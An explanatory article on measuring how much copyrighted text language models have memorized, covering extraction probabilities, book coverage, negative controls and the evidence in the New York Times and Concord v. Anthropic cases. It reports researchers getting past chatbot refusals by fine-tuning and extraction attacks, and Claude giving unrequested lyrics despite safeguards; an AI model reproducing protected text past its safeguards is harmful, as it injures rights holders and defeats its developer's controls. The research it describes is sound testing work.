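A tester can calculate *q* without generating any text. The tester feeds all 100 tokens into the model at once, and the model computes a probability for every possible next token at each position. A program looks up the probability of the token that came next in the original text and multiplies the last 50 probabilities together. Cooper and colleagues found that this takes less computation than generating a single greedy answer. To check that the calculated value predicts how often the model produces the text, Hayes and colleagues also generated 1,000 continuations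 for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the observed frequencies matched the calculated values.

The value of *q* depends on how the program picks tokens. Both teams limited it to the 40 most likely tokens at each step and rescaled their probabilities to add up to one. If any correct token falls outside the top 40, *q* is zero and no number of attempts will produce the passage.

### How many attempts a passage takes

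If the chance of success in one attempt is *q*, the chance of failure is 1 − *q*, and the chance of failing *n* times in a row is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. To succeed at least once with probability *p*, a user therefore needs 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ ≥ *p*. Solving for *n* gives

n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q).

The table applies this to a target of 50 tokens.

| Average probability per correct token | Extraction probability *q* | Attempts for an even chance | Attempts for a 95% chance |
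|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.61 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.98 | 0.36 | 2 | 7 |
| 0.90 | 0.005 | 135 | 580 |
| 0.87 | 0.001 | about 700 | about 3,000 |

A fall in the average probability per token from 0.98 to 0.90 makes a 50-token passage about 70 times less likely. The average here is the geometric mean, the single value that would give the same product if every token had it. An ordinary average can mislead because it can be high even for a passage the model could never produce. For example, it would be 0.98 if 49 correct tokens had a probability of 1 and the last had a probability of 0.

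Hayes and colleagues set no general limit for *n* or *p*, because the tolerable risk depends on the text. A thief who extracts credit card numbers can check each one elsewhere, so a single success in 500 attempts may be enough. A reader who wants a paragraph of a novel has no such check, so after 135 attempts she may have the right paragraph among 134 wrong ones without knowing which it is.

The formula also assumes that the user repeats the same prompt and lets the model sample its output at random. Someone with the weights can use a search method instead, so the formula doesn't give the least effort needed to recover the passage. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) adapts the formula to diffusion language models, which don't have to write from left to right, by multiplying the probability of each correct token at the step where the model fills it in.

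### Sliding a window across the book

Cooper and colleagues turned this measure of one passage into a measure of a whole book:

1. Take the first 100 tokens of the book. Use the first 50 as the prompt and the other 50 as the target, and calculate *q*.
2. Move forward by 10 characters, about two words, and repeat until the end of the book. *The Great Gatsby* has 270,870 characters, which makes roughly 27,000 windows.
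3. For each character in the book, record the highest *q* of any target that includes it. Plotted as a coloured strip, these values show which parts of the book the model has memorized.
4. Choose a threshold for *q* and calculate the coverage, which is the share of the book's characters that lie inside at least one target at or above the threshold.

The windows overlap because outsiders rarely know how a developer divided a book for training, and the same sentence can be easier to extract from one starting point than from another. The team compared steps of 1, 10, 50 and 100 characters. They found nearly as much with steps of 10 as with steps of 1, using a tenth of the computation.

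The overlap makes the measure generous in one respect. A target of 50 tokens is usually 150 to 200 characters long, so each character falls within 15 to 20 targets, and it counts as covered if any one of them passes. The other settings are strict, because the match must be exact and *q* must be at least 0.1%, a threshold that the team set high to exclude lucky guesses.

Coverage also depends on the length of the prompt. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* was about 12.5% with 50-token prompts and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. A coverage figure is hard to interpret unless the tester also reports the prompt length and the threshold.

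Even very high coverage does not prove that a user could get the model to output the book. Every window starts from 50 tokens of the real text, so someone using this method to obtain a novel would already need about half of its text.

### Results for 200 books

Earlier versions of the study covered 36 books and then 50. The 2026 version covers 200 books and 14 models, including nine from Meta's Llama series. The team picked 100 of the books at random from Books3 and chose the other 100, which include the *Kadrey* plaintiffs' books, many bestsellers and some obscure academic works. The team expected popular books to be memorized more, so the 200 are not a representative sample of Books3.

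Most models had memorized very little of most books. Even for Llama 3.1 70B, which memorized the most, coverage of most books was under 2%. Much of that was text that appears in many places, such as copyright notices, author biographies and famous quotations. But coverage of some books was much higher. The table shows coverage at the 0.1% threshold with 50-token prompts.

| Book | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 1 65B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
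|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 96.3% | 2.6% | 34.8% | 58.2% |
| *Nineteen Eighty-Four* | 81.2% | 16.2% | 67.3% | 30.6% |
| *The Hobbit* | 68.7% | 2.0% | 19.8% | 10.6% |
| *A Game of Thrones* | 39.4% | 0.8% | 3.3% | 1.3% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* (Ta-Nehisi Coates) | 14.3% | 1.5% | 8.4% | 4.4% |
| *The Water Dancer* (Coates) | 0.9% | 0.6% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
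| *The Bedwetter* (Sarah Silverman) | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| *Sandman Slim* (Richard Kadrey) | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.4% |

Coates, Silverman and Kadrey were all plaintiffs against Meta. The results for most of the other plaintiffs' books look like those for *Sandman Slim*.

The 96.3% for *Harry Potter* includes passages that would take a user around a thousand attempts each. At a threshold of 1%, coverage falls to 90.9%, and at 10% to 75.4%. At 50%, where a user would need only about two attempts per passage, it is still 43.3%, compared with 0.1% for *Sandman Slim*.

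Popularity explains part of the pattern, because fans and pirates copy popular books all over the internet and a developer's filters won't catch every duplicate. But *The Alchemist*, one of the random picks, had 49% coverage, so heavy memorization was not confined to the hand-picked bestsellers.

Models of similar size differ widely on the same book, and popularity doesn't explain why. Meta trained both Llama 1 65B and Llama 3.1 70B on Books3, yet the newer model's coverage of *Harry Potter* is almost three times as high. Cooper and colleagues say they don't know what happened in the Llama 3 series, but they doubt that a relatively small number of duplicates can account for all of the increase. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B predicts text better on average than Llama 3.1 70B but memorized less of these books, so being better at predicting English doesn't explain the increase either.

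### Generating a whole book

Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of *Harry Potter* suggested that the model might be able to write out the book without being given the real text along the way. Cooper and colleagues tested this with about 100 lines of standard code. They gave the model the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D" and had it add 50 tokens at a time, using beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation. Each later prompt was the model's own recent output, up to 3,000 tokens, with no more text supplied from the book.

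The team did help the model in one way, by having the code insert the chapter headings ("CHAPTER TWO", "CHAPTER THREE" and so on), because the model tended to stop at the end of a chapter. Getting the setup right took nine runs, three of them for debugging.

The result was the near-complete copy of the 304-page book that Lemley and Cooper describe in their legal article. The two texts matched 99.2% when the researchers compared them word by word, and 93.4% when they compared whole sentences, where one changed comma can spoil a match. Most of the differences were in formatting or between British and American spelling, and the model occasionally skipped a one-line paragraph. One line that the model seemed to have invented, in which Hagrid talks about returning a motorbike, appears in editions printed before 2004, so the model was probably trained on at least two versions of the book.

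The same code also extracted much of "The Case for Reparations", a long essay in *We Were Eight Years in Power* by Coates, a plaintiff in *Kadrey*. Starting from the essay's 19-word first sentence, Llama 3.1 70B generated the first two-thirds of the essay, about 10,000 words, almost verbatim. The judge in *Kadrey* had noted that neither side produced evidence of sizable extraction from the books in the case. The book's 14% coverage would not have suggested such a long copy, because an average over a book can hide a heavily memorized chapter, just as an average over a dataset can hide a heavily memorized book.

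The procedure failed with *Sandman Slim*. Given the first paragraph, the model wrote its own story in a similar style and eventually looped back to the opening. The team found no copied text after the prompt. But the story included the title character's nickname and the name of another character, Mason Faim, so the model had learned something about the novel without memorizing its prose.

### Counting near-verbatim copies

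All the coverage figures above include only exact matches, punctuation included. Copyright law doesn't require an exact match, so a passage copied with one space missing still counts as a copy. Researchers required exact matches largely because counting near-verbatim ones took too much computation.

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token passage has more than a trillion variants that differ from it in at most two tokens, too many for a tester to calculate the probability of each. She could instead generate many continuations and count the near-matches, but she would need about 100,000 per passage to measure a probability of 0.1% reliably.

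*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to estimate the probability that a model will reproduce a passage nearly verbatim, using much less computation. The program starts with the prompt and keeps a list of the 20 most probable continuations. At each step it extends each of them with the 40 most likely next tokens, which gives 800 candidates, and keeps the 20 most probable. After the fiftieth token it keeps all 800 and checks which are within five edits of the original, where an edit means inserting, deleting or replacing one token. The estimate is the sum of the probabilities of the candidates that pass this check. The method takes about as much computation as generating 20 continuations.

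The estimate can't be too high, because it adds up the exact probabilities of different texts that qualify as near-copies, but it can be too low, because the search may have dropped some near-copies. For memorized text, the search tends to miss little. Any 50-token continuation with a probability of at least 0.1% must use the model's most likely token in at least 41 of the 50 positions, and the search concentrates on such texts. In one example from *The Great Gatsby*, it found 89% of the probability that the team had estimated from 10,000 generated continuations.

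Another *Gatsby* passage shows how much an exact test can miss. Llama 1 13B reproduces it exactly with a probability of 0.14. One near-copy has a probability of 0.15, and a third version 0.07. The exact text and all the near-copies the search found have a combined probability of at least 0.72. By the formula for attempts, a user would need five tries for an even chance of getting the exact text, but only one if near-copies also count.

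The effect is larger in bigger models. When the researchers ran Llama 2 on *Gatsby*, allowing near-copies added 76 extractable passages for the 7B version and 1,606 for the 70B version. For 1,289 of those 1,606, the probability of the exact text was zero. Many of the differences were trivial. In one case, the model added a space after a dash, and that near-copy had a probability of 0.78. Allowing near-copies also raised the share of Wikipedia passages extractable from the open-weight model OLMo 2 32B from 1.42% to 2.57%. The coverage figures for the 200 books are therefore probably too low, especially for the largest models.

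### Trouble for defendants

AI companies have told courts that their models contain only "statistical correlations" and no particular creative work. That is close to true of *Sandman Slim*, but for *Harry Potter* and Llama 3.1 70B it is false in any sense that matters to Rowling, because someone with the weights and a few opening words can generate the book. A low average rate across books doesn't change that, because hers is one of the exceptions.

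Models of similar size memorized very different amounts of the same novels, which suggests that developers' choices make a large difference. This weakens the argument that memorization is an unavoidable by-product of training on books. Cooper and colleagues think policymakers may be less willing to protect a company that made choices known to increase memorization, such as deliberately repeating certain books in the training data.

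Defendants rely heavily on *Authors Guild v. Google*, the 2015 appeals court decision that allowed Google to scan millions of books for a search engine that displayed only snippets. The plaintiffs argued that hackers might steal the full scans, but the court disagreed. No one needs to hack anything to get at the text in Llama 3.1 70B, because Meta gave the weights away. Users downloaded them about 105,000 times from one website in May 2025 alone.

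The results are less damaging on market harm. Cooper and colleagues think people are unlikely to use a model to pirate novels, because there are easier ways to do it. All 14 models continue a text without the chat training and filters of a commercial product, so the figures can't be assumed to apply to ChatGPT or Claude.

### Trouble for class actions

The same unevenness makes it harder for authors to sue together, and it can occur even among one author's books. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of Coates's three books in the study was 14.3%, 0.9% and zero. Cooper and colleagues conclude that class actions are ill-suited to claims about memorization, and that proving such claims might require testing every book individually.

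This conclusion suits the AI companies that Lemley has represented, but it follows from the coverage figures. Anyone can check those figures because the team has published its code and its results for every book.

Computing time alone may not rule out testing all of Books3. The test would take over a thousand processor-years for the study's 14 models together, but only around 70 for a single model of average speed. A large AI company with a thousand spare processors could test that one model in about a month, though the biggest models would take longer.

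Authors could then propose a narrower class, limited to one model and to books above a certain coverage. That class would include Rowling but exclude Kadrey and Silverman. The parties would still have to agree on the test, which would determine who belongs to the class. With a 50% cut-off, *Beloved* would be excluded if the test used 50-token prompts but included if it used 800-token prompts.

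## How to rule out coincidence and leaked text

A test with careless settings can count passages that the model never memorized. The model may guess the right words because it is good at English, or the tester's prompt may already contain them, an error known as prompt leakage. Both errors are at issue in a dispute over *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026), which reported recovering up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books from commercial models.

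### Why researchers usually require 50 tokens

Suppose a model has never seen a novel but is fluent enough to give each correct next token an average probability of 0.4 (an invented figure). Its chance of matching the novel's next five words, or about 7 tokens, is roughly 1 in 600. The chance falls to about 1 in 10,000 for 10 tokens and about 1 in 10²⁰ for 50 tokens. A tester who generates a few thousand outputs should expect several five-word matches and no 50-token matches.

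Testing longer passages also helps rule out coincidence, because novels are full of short, predictable phrases such as "shook his head and looked away". A passage of 50 tokens nearly always includes a name, an unusual verb or a plot turn that a model that hadn't seen the text would fail to predict.

To rule out coincidence, researchers usually count only matches of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Cooper and colleagues say it is uncontroversial in machine learning that extracting a training passage is evidence of memorization. They quote Carlini's view that when the passage is long and unusual enough, storage inside the model is "the only possible explanation".

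The threshold of 50 is only a convention. A model can reach it by counting from one to fifty, without having memorized any particular page of numbers. It may also have memorized a distinctive ten-word sentence, although a match that short can't prove it. The threshold doesn't settle infringement either, since the Munich court found 15 words of a lyric enough.

### Testing text the model has never seen

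A tester can measure how often a test gives false positives by running a negative control, which is the same test on text the model cannot have been trained on. Every success is a false positive because the model can't have memorized that text.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) begin *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* with a deliberately absurd test. They pasted passages into a prompt and asked OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, to repeat them. The model reproduced 70.1% of 3,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 70.6% of 3,000 passages from after its training, so the first figure is not evidence of memorization.

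Serious methods can fail in the same way. One published method searches for a string of tokens that makes a model output a target sentence, and counts the sentence as memorized if the string is shorter than the sentence. The team applied a slightly relaxed version to Llama 2 13B and found a qualifying string for a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. They also found one for a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in the 2026 NBA Finals, years after the model's training had ended. That string contained several of the remark's words.

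The team then ran a standard extraction test with greedy decoding on OLMo 2. They used 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from articles dated 2024, after the training cutoff. The prompts had the usual 50 tokens, but the continuation was either 10 or 50 tokens long.

| Length of the continuation | Success on training passages | False positive rate, from later passages |
|---|---|---|
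| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

At 10 tokens, the false positive rate is about a quarter of the apparent extraction rate. Anyone who tested only the training passages would have attributed the whole 7.54% to memorization. The 0.04% false positive rate at 50 tokens comes from a single later passage, which repeats text the model had probably seen.

Controls can also set the threshold for an extraction probability. The tester scores *N* control passages, scores the passage in question, and calculates

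p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (N + 1).

If a passage scores higher than all 999 controls, its p-value is 1 in 1,000. A passage the model had not memorized would score that high only about once in 1,000 tests, provided that it resembles the controls in source, format and length. That rate applies to each passage tested, so someone who tests 27,000 windows of a novel at this level should expect about 27 false positives even if the model has memorized none of it.

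With this method, short targets need far higher probability thresholds. To keep false positives rare on Wikipedia, the team had to require a probability above 0.95 for 10-token targets, but only above about 9 in a million for 50-token targets. After subtracting an allowed false positive rate of about 0.1%, they could show memorization for 2.64% of the 50-token targets but only 1.06% of the 10-token targets, even though the shorter targets had produced far more matches.

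### Books published after training

The closest thing to a control for a single book is a newer book by the same author. Cooper and colleagues paired four books from Books3 with books published after the training cutoff of Llama 3.1 70B. They slid the same 100-token window across both books in each pair and used the highest passage score in the newer book as the threshold for the older one.

| Book in the training data | Newer book used as a control | Coverage above the threshold |
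|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* (Dan Brown) | *The Secret of Secrets* | 68.5% |
| *The Hunger Games* (Suzanne Collins) | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 53.3% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* (Ta-Nehisi Coates) | *The Message* | 31.3% |
| *Killer Instinct* (Joseph Finder) | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | almost none |

The thresholds ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹. Even the most predictable passages in the newer books therefore had an average probability per token of less than 0.4. The earlier study of 200 books used a threshold of 0.1%, which is at least 10¹⁸ times as high, so coincidence is not a serious explanation for its results on *Harry Potter*.

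A newer book can contain older text that the model has already seen. *Sunrise on the Reaping* repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which was almost certainly in the model's training data. Leaving these quotations in raises the threshold and hides real memorization in *The Hunger Games*, but removing every high-scoring passage lets a tester lower the threshold to suit her case. The team therefore removed only quotations that they could trace on the web to a source from before the cutoff, and a person had to check each step.

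The two books must also be comparable. Two of the newer books continue the same series as their partners, with some of the same characters, but an author's style can still change over twenty years. The Sherlock Holmes stories cannot have a newer partner by the same author, because Arthur Conan Doyle died in 1930. Cooper and colleagues suggest using other recent mysteries, or recent English prose in general, and making a weaker claim as a result. Researchers could instead test the old book on a model that was not trained on it, but such a model is hard to find for a bestseller.

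Some researchers argue that extraction is unreliable evidence because models can complete real text that did not appear verbatim in their training data. Cooper and colleagues reply that near-copies of that text were probably in the data, and that a failure of one procedure doesn't discredit another that has proper controls. Their reply is persuasive for long passages, but the tester still has to search for near-copies, which requires access to the training data or a good substitute.

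A passage can also clear the threshold but be impossible to extract in practice. At a probability of 10⁻²¹, a user would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for a 95% chance of success, which would take almost seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts a second. The team therefore reserves the term "extractable memorization" for text that beats the controls and also appears within a realistic number of attempts. With 100,000 attempts per passage, they could expect to extract 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* exactly, or 18.7% counting near-verbatim copies. Experts in a lawsuit could therefore truthfully report very different figures, with the author's expert citing 68.5% and the developer's citing 12.3%.

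### The "Alignment Whack-a-Mole" experiment

The original *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, by three computer scientists and Jane Ginsburg, a copyright scholar at Columbia Law School, included neither kind of control. The team worked with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1, which normally refuse to reproduce long copyrighted passages. Liu and colleagues got past that safeguard by fine-tuning the models (training them further on a smaller set of examples) to expand plot summaries into full prose.

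The team then tested each model on 81 books left out of the fine-tuning. For 30 of the books, the fine-tuning examples came from the same author's other work. For the other 51, they came only from novels by Haruki Murakami. The team split each test book into excerpts of 300 to 500 words, had GPT-4o summarize each excerpt, and generated 100 outputs from each summary.

They scored the outputs with a measure called book memorization coverage:

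1. Compare every output with the whole book and mark each run of at least five matching words.
2. Unmark any stretch of five or more words that also appears in the prompt, and drop whatever is left of a run if it is shorter than five words.
3. Combine the marks from all the outputs. Coverage is the share of the book's words that have a mark.

Suppose a novel contains this invented 18-word sentence: "Marta carried the brass lantern down to the boathouse before dawn, and the dog would not follow her." The summary in the prompt reads: "Before dawn, Marta takes a brass lantern to the boathouse. Her dog refuses to go with her." Three of the 100 outputs contain matches.

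| Output | Matching words |
|---|---|
| "Marta carried the brass lantern down the steps." | Marta carried the brass lantern down |
| "She had gone down to the boathouse before dawn, alone." | down to the boathouse before dawn |
| "He whistled, and the dog would not follow." | and the dog would not follow |

The second step removes nothing, because the summary and the book never share more than three words in a row. Coverage is 17 of 18 words, or 94%, although no output matched more than six words in a row. The prompt also supplied Marta, the lantern, the boathouse, the dawn and the dog.

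On the real books, coverage reached 91.9% for GPT-4o on Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* and 85.1% for Gemini on Yuval Noah Harari's *Sapiens*. Coverage averaged 35% for the books tested after fine-tuning on the same author and 49% for those tested after fine-tuning on Murakami. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o averaged 7.4% when given the same kind of summaries, and its longest match was 26 words. Liu and colleagues concluded that the models had stored the books during their original training and that fine-tuning had restored access to them.

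### Cooper's critique

In September 2026, Cooper published a critique of the paper because plaintiffs had been asking him whether they could cite it. He argued that the headline coverage figures are not a valid measure of memorization. He also worried about the money and incentives that litigation has brought to the field.

His first objection was to the five-word minimum. The study had 243 results, one for each pairing of book and model. In 24, reported coverage was 20–51% even though no output reproduced more than 20 consecutive words of the excerpt it was supposed to expand. For John Grisham's *The Client*, GPT-4o's coverage was 47% and its longest such match was 20 words.

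Generating many outputs makes chance matches even more common. A book of 100,000 words yields about 250 excerpts, and 100 outputs for each come to about 10 million words. The scoring program checks whether each five-word run in these outputs appears anywhere in the book. That makes about a trillion possible pairings, many of which will match by chance.

Cooper's second objection was prompt leakage. The trimming step removes phrases the model copied from the summary, but not phrases it put together from the summary's words, as in the example of Marta and the lantern. When the summary gives who went where and in what order, a capable model has few natural ways to write some of these sentences.

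He also objected that the team had not run the full procedure on books published after the models' training. For comparison, they had instead fine-tuned the models on computer-generated stories and tested them on Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*. They described the result as "near-zero extraction", but GPT-4o's coverage was 19.4%, up from 6.3% before fine-tuning, and its longest match stayed at 18 words. Cooper pointed out that a score can't count as almost nothing in a comparison if the same score counts as a fifth of a book in a main result.

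The comparison is still some evidence of memorization. After fine-tuning on Murakami, GPT-4o's coverage of *The Handmaid's Tale* was 72%, far above 19.4%. Cooper responds that training on real novels may also make a model better at turning a summary into novel-like prose, which would produce more short matches without any memorization. Only a test on books absent from the model's training data could separate this effect from memorization.

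### The revised paper

Liu and colleagues do not appear to have published a separate reply. The current version of their paper does not cite the critique, but it includes three analyses relevant to it.

The team added a breakdown by match length, which Cooper had said was missing. It assigns each covered word to the longest match that contains it.

| Length of the longest match | Share of covered words, same-author fine-tuning | Share of covered words, Murakami fine-tuning |
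|---|---|---|
| 5–9 words | 89.8% | 76.6% |
| 10–19 words | 6.7% | 11.7% |
| 20–49 words | 1.8% | 6.1% |
| 50 words or more | 1.7% | 5.6% |

The breakdown largely supports Cooper's objection to the averages. With Murakami fine-tuning, the models covered 49% of the average book, but matches of 50 words or more made up only about 3% of its text. But among the most heavily memorized books, GPT-4o's matches of that length covered 68.9% of *Coraline* and 43.6% each of *The Hunger Games* and *Twilight*.

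The team also estimated how much coverage arises by chance. Average coverage was 0.9% when they compared 30 of the books with unrelated books, and 11.1% when they compared the same 30 with the models' outputs for unrelated books. The second figure is the relevant one because the models' outputs contain far more text than a single book and have their own stock phrases. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), a study of models that tidy up reverse-engineered software, also recommends building a chance baseline from a system's own outputs rather than from comparisons between reference texts.

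The 11.1% floor is nearly a third of the 35% average for same-author fine-tuning, so coincidence alone could matter a good deal there. The real floor may be higher, because this control can't detect leakage. Its outputs came from summaries of other books, which lacked the names and events of the book under comparison.

The third analysis does address leakage. Liu and colleagues checked 73,170 combinations of excerpt and model for a correlation between the summary's overlap with the excerpt and the length of the longest match. They found almost none, with every coefficient between −0.09 and 0.09. If the longest matches came from the summaries, summaries with more overlap should have produced longer ones. But the analysis doesn't cover the five-word matches that make up most of the coverage. The summaries also contained, on average, 57% of the names in the excerpt, which the model could reuse.

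The paper also reports that the three models' coverage scores for the same books agree closely, and attributes this to shared training data. But all three models received the same summaries, so leakage could also explain some of the agreement.

### The long matches survive

The longest matches in a single output run to about 460 words, or roughly 620 tokens. They are too long to be explained by luck or by a summary, and Cooper himself accepts that a model could not reconstruct even 200 words verbatim from a summary. When a model was fine-tuned only on Murakami and produced text by George R. R. Martin, the fine-tuning examples did not supply that text. The models must have stored these passages during earlier training.

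The location of some matches is further evidence against leakage, because a prompt about one scene is very unlikely to leak the exact wording of another. Among GPT-4o's matches of more than 20 words, 39.9% came from a part of the book other than the one summarized in the prompt.

But the long matches don't show that a user could obtain a readable book this way. The outputs mix real passages with invented ones, sometimes out of order, and the user would need the book itself to write the summaries and identify the real passages. Cooper put the cost of GPT-4o's outputs at about $11,500, or around $140 for each of the 81 books.

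Liu and colleagues nevertheless argue that the outputs "could well substitute for the source works", and that a developer's fair use defence is weaker if its safeguards fail. The claim about safeguards has some support in *Authors Guild v. Google*, where the judges relied on Google's good security. The claim about substitution is much harder to defend. Authors Alliance, a nonprofit that promotes wide access to authors' work, argues in its commentary *On Memorization* that a passage without the rest of the book does not compete in the same market. That is probably right for a novel, but less so for a poem or a short essay, where a 400-word passage may be most of the work.

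### A checklist for any reported match

1. Find the longest run of matching words in a single output. If it is shorter than about 37 words, don't accept it as proof of memorization without a control.
2. Look for text that a fluent writer could guess or that appears in many places, such as idioms, famous quotations and copyright notices.
3. Read the whole prompt, including any summary, and discount names and events as well as copied phrases. Check also that the system could not search the web.
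4. Ask for results on comparable text from after the model's training, with the same prompts, number of outputs and scoring rule. Check that text for quotations from older works.
5. If the tester reports coverage, ask how much of it comes from matches of 50 tokens or more, and whether the program joined pieces from different outputs.
6. Find out how many passages and attempts lie behind the result, including the failures.
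7. Check whether the tester fixed the method in advance and ran it more than once. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* recommends both, and its authors' repeat run cost $1.19.
8. Compare the claim with the evidence. A passage that beats the controls may be memorized, but it is extractable only if someone can get it out in a realistic number of attempts.

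## How commercial chatbots are tested for copied text

Several items on that checklist are hard to apply to a commercial chatbot, because the tester sees only its answers, not its token probabilities or training data. With an open-weight model, a tester can calculate the probability that it will output a given passage in a single pass. With ChatGPT or Claude, she has to estimate that probability by sending the same prompt many times and counting how often the answer copies the passage.

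Counting copies works badly when they are rare. If each attempt has a chance *q* of producing a copy, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is 5% when *q* is about 3/*n*. A tester who gets no copy in 1,000 attempts can conclude, with 95% confidence, only that *q* is below about 0.3%. It could still exceed the 0.1% threshold that Cooper and colleagues used for open-weight models.

### What lies between the weights and the user

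Safety training changes how a model responds to a test. Chatbots tend to reply to a message instead of continuing it, so they usually fail the standard extraction test even on text they have memorized. They may also refuse. If the model does start to recite a book, a separate filter may cut off the answer. The chance that a user sees a copy is then

P(copy seen) = P(no refusal) × P(model reproduces the text, if it doesn't refuse) × P(filter misses it).

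A chatbot can have a low rate of copied text because it has good safeguards or because it memorized little, and testers can't tell which from its outputs alone. As an invented example, suppose one chatbot answers 10% of requests for a poem, reproduces the poem in half of those answers, and has a filter that misses 2% of copies. Another has no safeguards but reproduces the poem only once in 1,000 attempts. Users of both see one copy per 1,000 requests, but without its safeguards the first chatbot would reproduce the poem half the time.

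Web search can make a test overstate memorization through a form of prompt leakage, in which the chatbot fetches the text that it then repeats. That output may still infringe copyright. The *New York Times* complaint included both articles that GPT-4 continued from memory and answers from Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which searched the web. Only the GPT-4 output is evidence about the weights, so testers measuring memorization have to turn search off.

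Companies also change their products, sometimes without announcing it, so a tester who repeats an experiment six months later may be using a different model or filter under the same name. Each attempt costs money, and the terms of use may forbid the test. A company can close the account of a researcher who breaks those terms, whereas a plaintiff can ask for access through discovery.

### The *New York Times* exhibits

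One exhibit to the *Times* complaint of December 2023 contained 100 examples like the taxi article. For each, the newspaper split an article in two, gave GPT-4 the first part, and printed the model's continuation beside the original, with the matching words in red.

In its February 2024 motion to dismiss, OpenAI went further than it had in its public reply a month earlier. It alleged that the *Times* had paid someone to "hack" OpenAI's products, had needed tens of thousands of attempts, and had used deceptive prompts that broke the terms of use. A lawyer for the newspaper answered that it had simply used the products to look for evidence of copying.

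Even if OpenAI's count is correct, it does little to weaken the evidence of memorization. Fifty thousand attempts would be 500 for each example, and a model that had not memorized an article would be no more likely to produce several hundred matching words by luck on the five-hundredth attempt than on the first. But the exhibit lists only successes, so nobody can calculate a success rate from it.

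A month before the newspaper sued, Milad Nasr, Carlini and colleagues published a large extraction from ChatGPT. They got past the chatbot's safety training and recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages for about $200 in queries. They didn't have OpenAI's training data, so they compared the outputs with a large collection of text that the company had probably used, and counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens. The longest match was slightly over 4,000 characters. The prompts were unrelated to the recovered text, which rules out prompt leakage. But the team couldn't choose which text the model would reproduce, so the method was of little use to an author who wanted to test one book.

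### The lyrics in *Concord v. Anthropic*

Investigators for Universal, Concord and ABKCO, the music publishers suing Anthropic, used a simpler test, asking Claude for song lyrics. Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that Claude produced verbatim or near-verbatim lyrics to all 499 songs when asked directly, and also reproduced lyrics in response to dozens of indirect requests. The publishers compared the outputs with the original lyrics, and their linguistics expert, Robert Leonard, confirmed the overlap in a separate analysis.

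As in the Munich case against OpenAI, such requests give good evidence of memorization if search was off. But 499 is the number of songs, not attempts, so it does not show how likely a request is to succeed.

Anthropic's main objection is about who made the copies, as in the case of the cable company and its subscribers. In an early brief, Anthropic (2024) argued that the publishers' "attacks" on Claude were the "volitional conduct", or deliberate copying, that direct liability requires. If the person who types the prompt is the copier, an investigator working for a song's owner copies with the owner's permission, so nobody has infringed.

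The publishers cite cases in which courts accepted copies delivered to a plaintiff's investigator as proof of infringement. They add that Anthropic, not its users, chose the training data. That answers only part of the objection, since choosing training data is different from asking for a particular lyric.

The same problem affected the publishers' claims that Anthropic was liable for infringement by its users. Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) reports that the court at first found their case insufficient to establish that third parties had infringed. Output obtained by an investigator can't establish this, because it does not show that anyone else received the lyrics. The publishers amended the claims, and the judge let them proceed in October 2025, Loeb & Loeb report. But the publishers dropped them in April 2026, the night before Anthropic filed its summary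 judgment brief, according to PayAuthors' account of that brief. Who does the copying is therefore now central to the dispute over outputs.

The publishers' best evidence that Claude gives users lyrics they didn't request comes from Anthropic's own records. Music Business Worldwide's *UMG, Concord, and ABKCO file new motion* (2026) reports their claim that Claude gave users lyrics in response to requests for translations, chords, homework help and new songs. In many cases, the publishers say, the user had not asked for existing lyrics. It is hard to argue that such a user chose to copy them. Measuring how often this happened requires samples of real conversations.

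The publishers also cite a fine-tuning dataset that Anthropic had published. They say that it contains requests for lyrics to songs in the suit and that human reviewers preferred accurate lyrics to inaccurate ones. If that is right, some of the later training that turned Claude into an assistant also rewarded it for reciting lyrics. The publishers argue from this that Anthropic copied the lyrics so that Claude could answer requests for them.

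Anthropic says it has long had safeguards against reproducing lyrics and later strengthened them. The publishers reply that Claude still produced lyrics from "American Girl", "Dog Days Are Over" and "White Christmas" after they sued. These examples show that the safeguards sometimes failed, but there are too few to measure how much the safeguards reduced copying.

### The judge's trouble with categories

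The publishers' motion covers several kinds of output, and they differ in what they prove.

| Output | Evidence of memorization | Main legal dispute |
|---|---|---|
| A song's lyrics, on request | Strong, if search is off | Whether the user or Anthropic made the copy, and whether it replaces a licensed lyrics site |
| Lyrics that the user did not ask for | Strong, if search is off | How the user can be responsible |
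| A mash-up of real lyrics and other text | Depends on the length of the real lines | Whether the new work is fair use |
| New lyrics with no copied lines | None | Whether a flood of AI songs can count as market harm |

The result for all 499 songs belongs in the top row. It does not show whether a mash-up is fair use or whether AI-written lyrics take work from songwriters.

Anthropic defends its training as a whole, describing lyrics as a small part of billions of works. According to PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026), the publishers argued in August that Anthropic's fair use defence fails because it has no particular need for lyrics, and that Claude's lyric outputs show why the company copied them.

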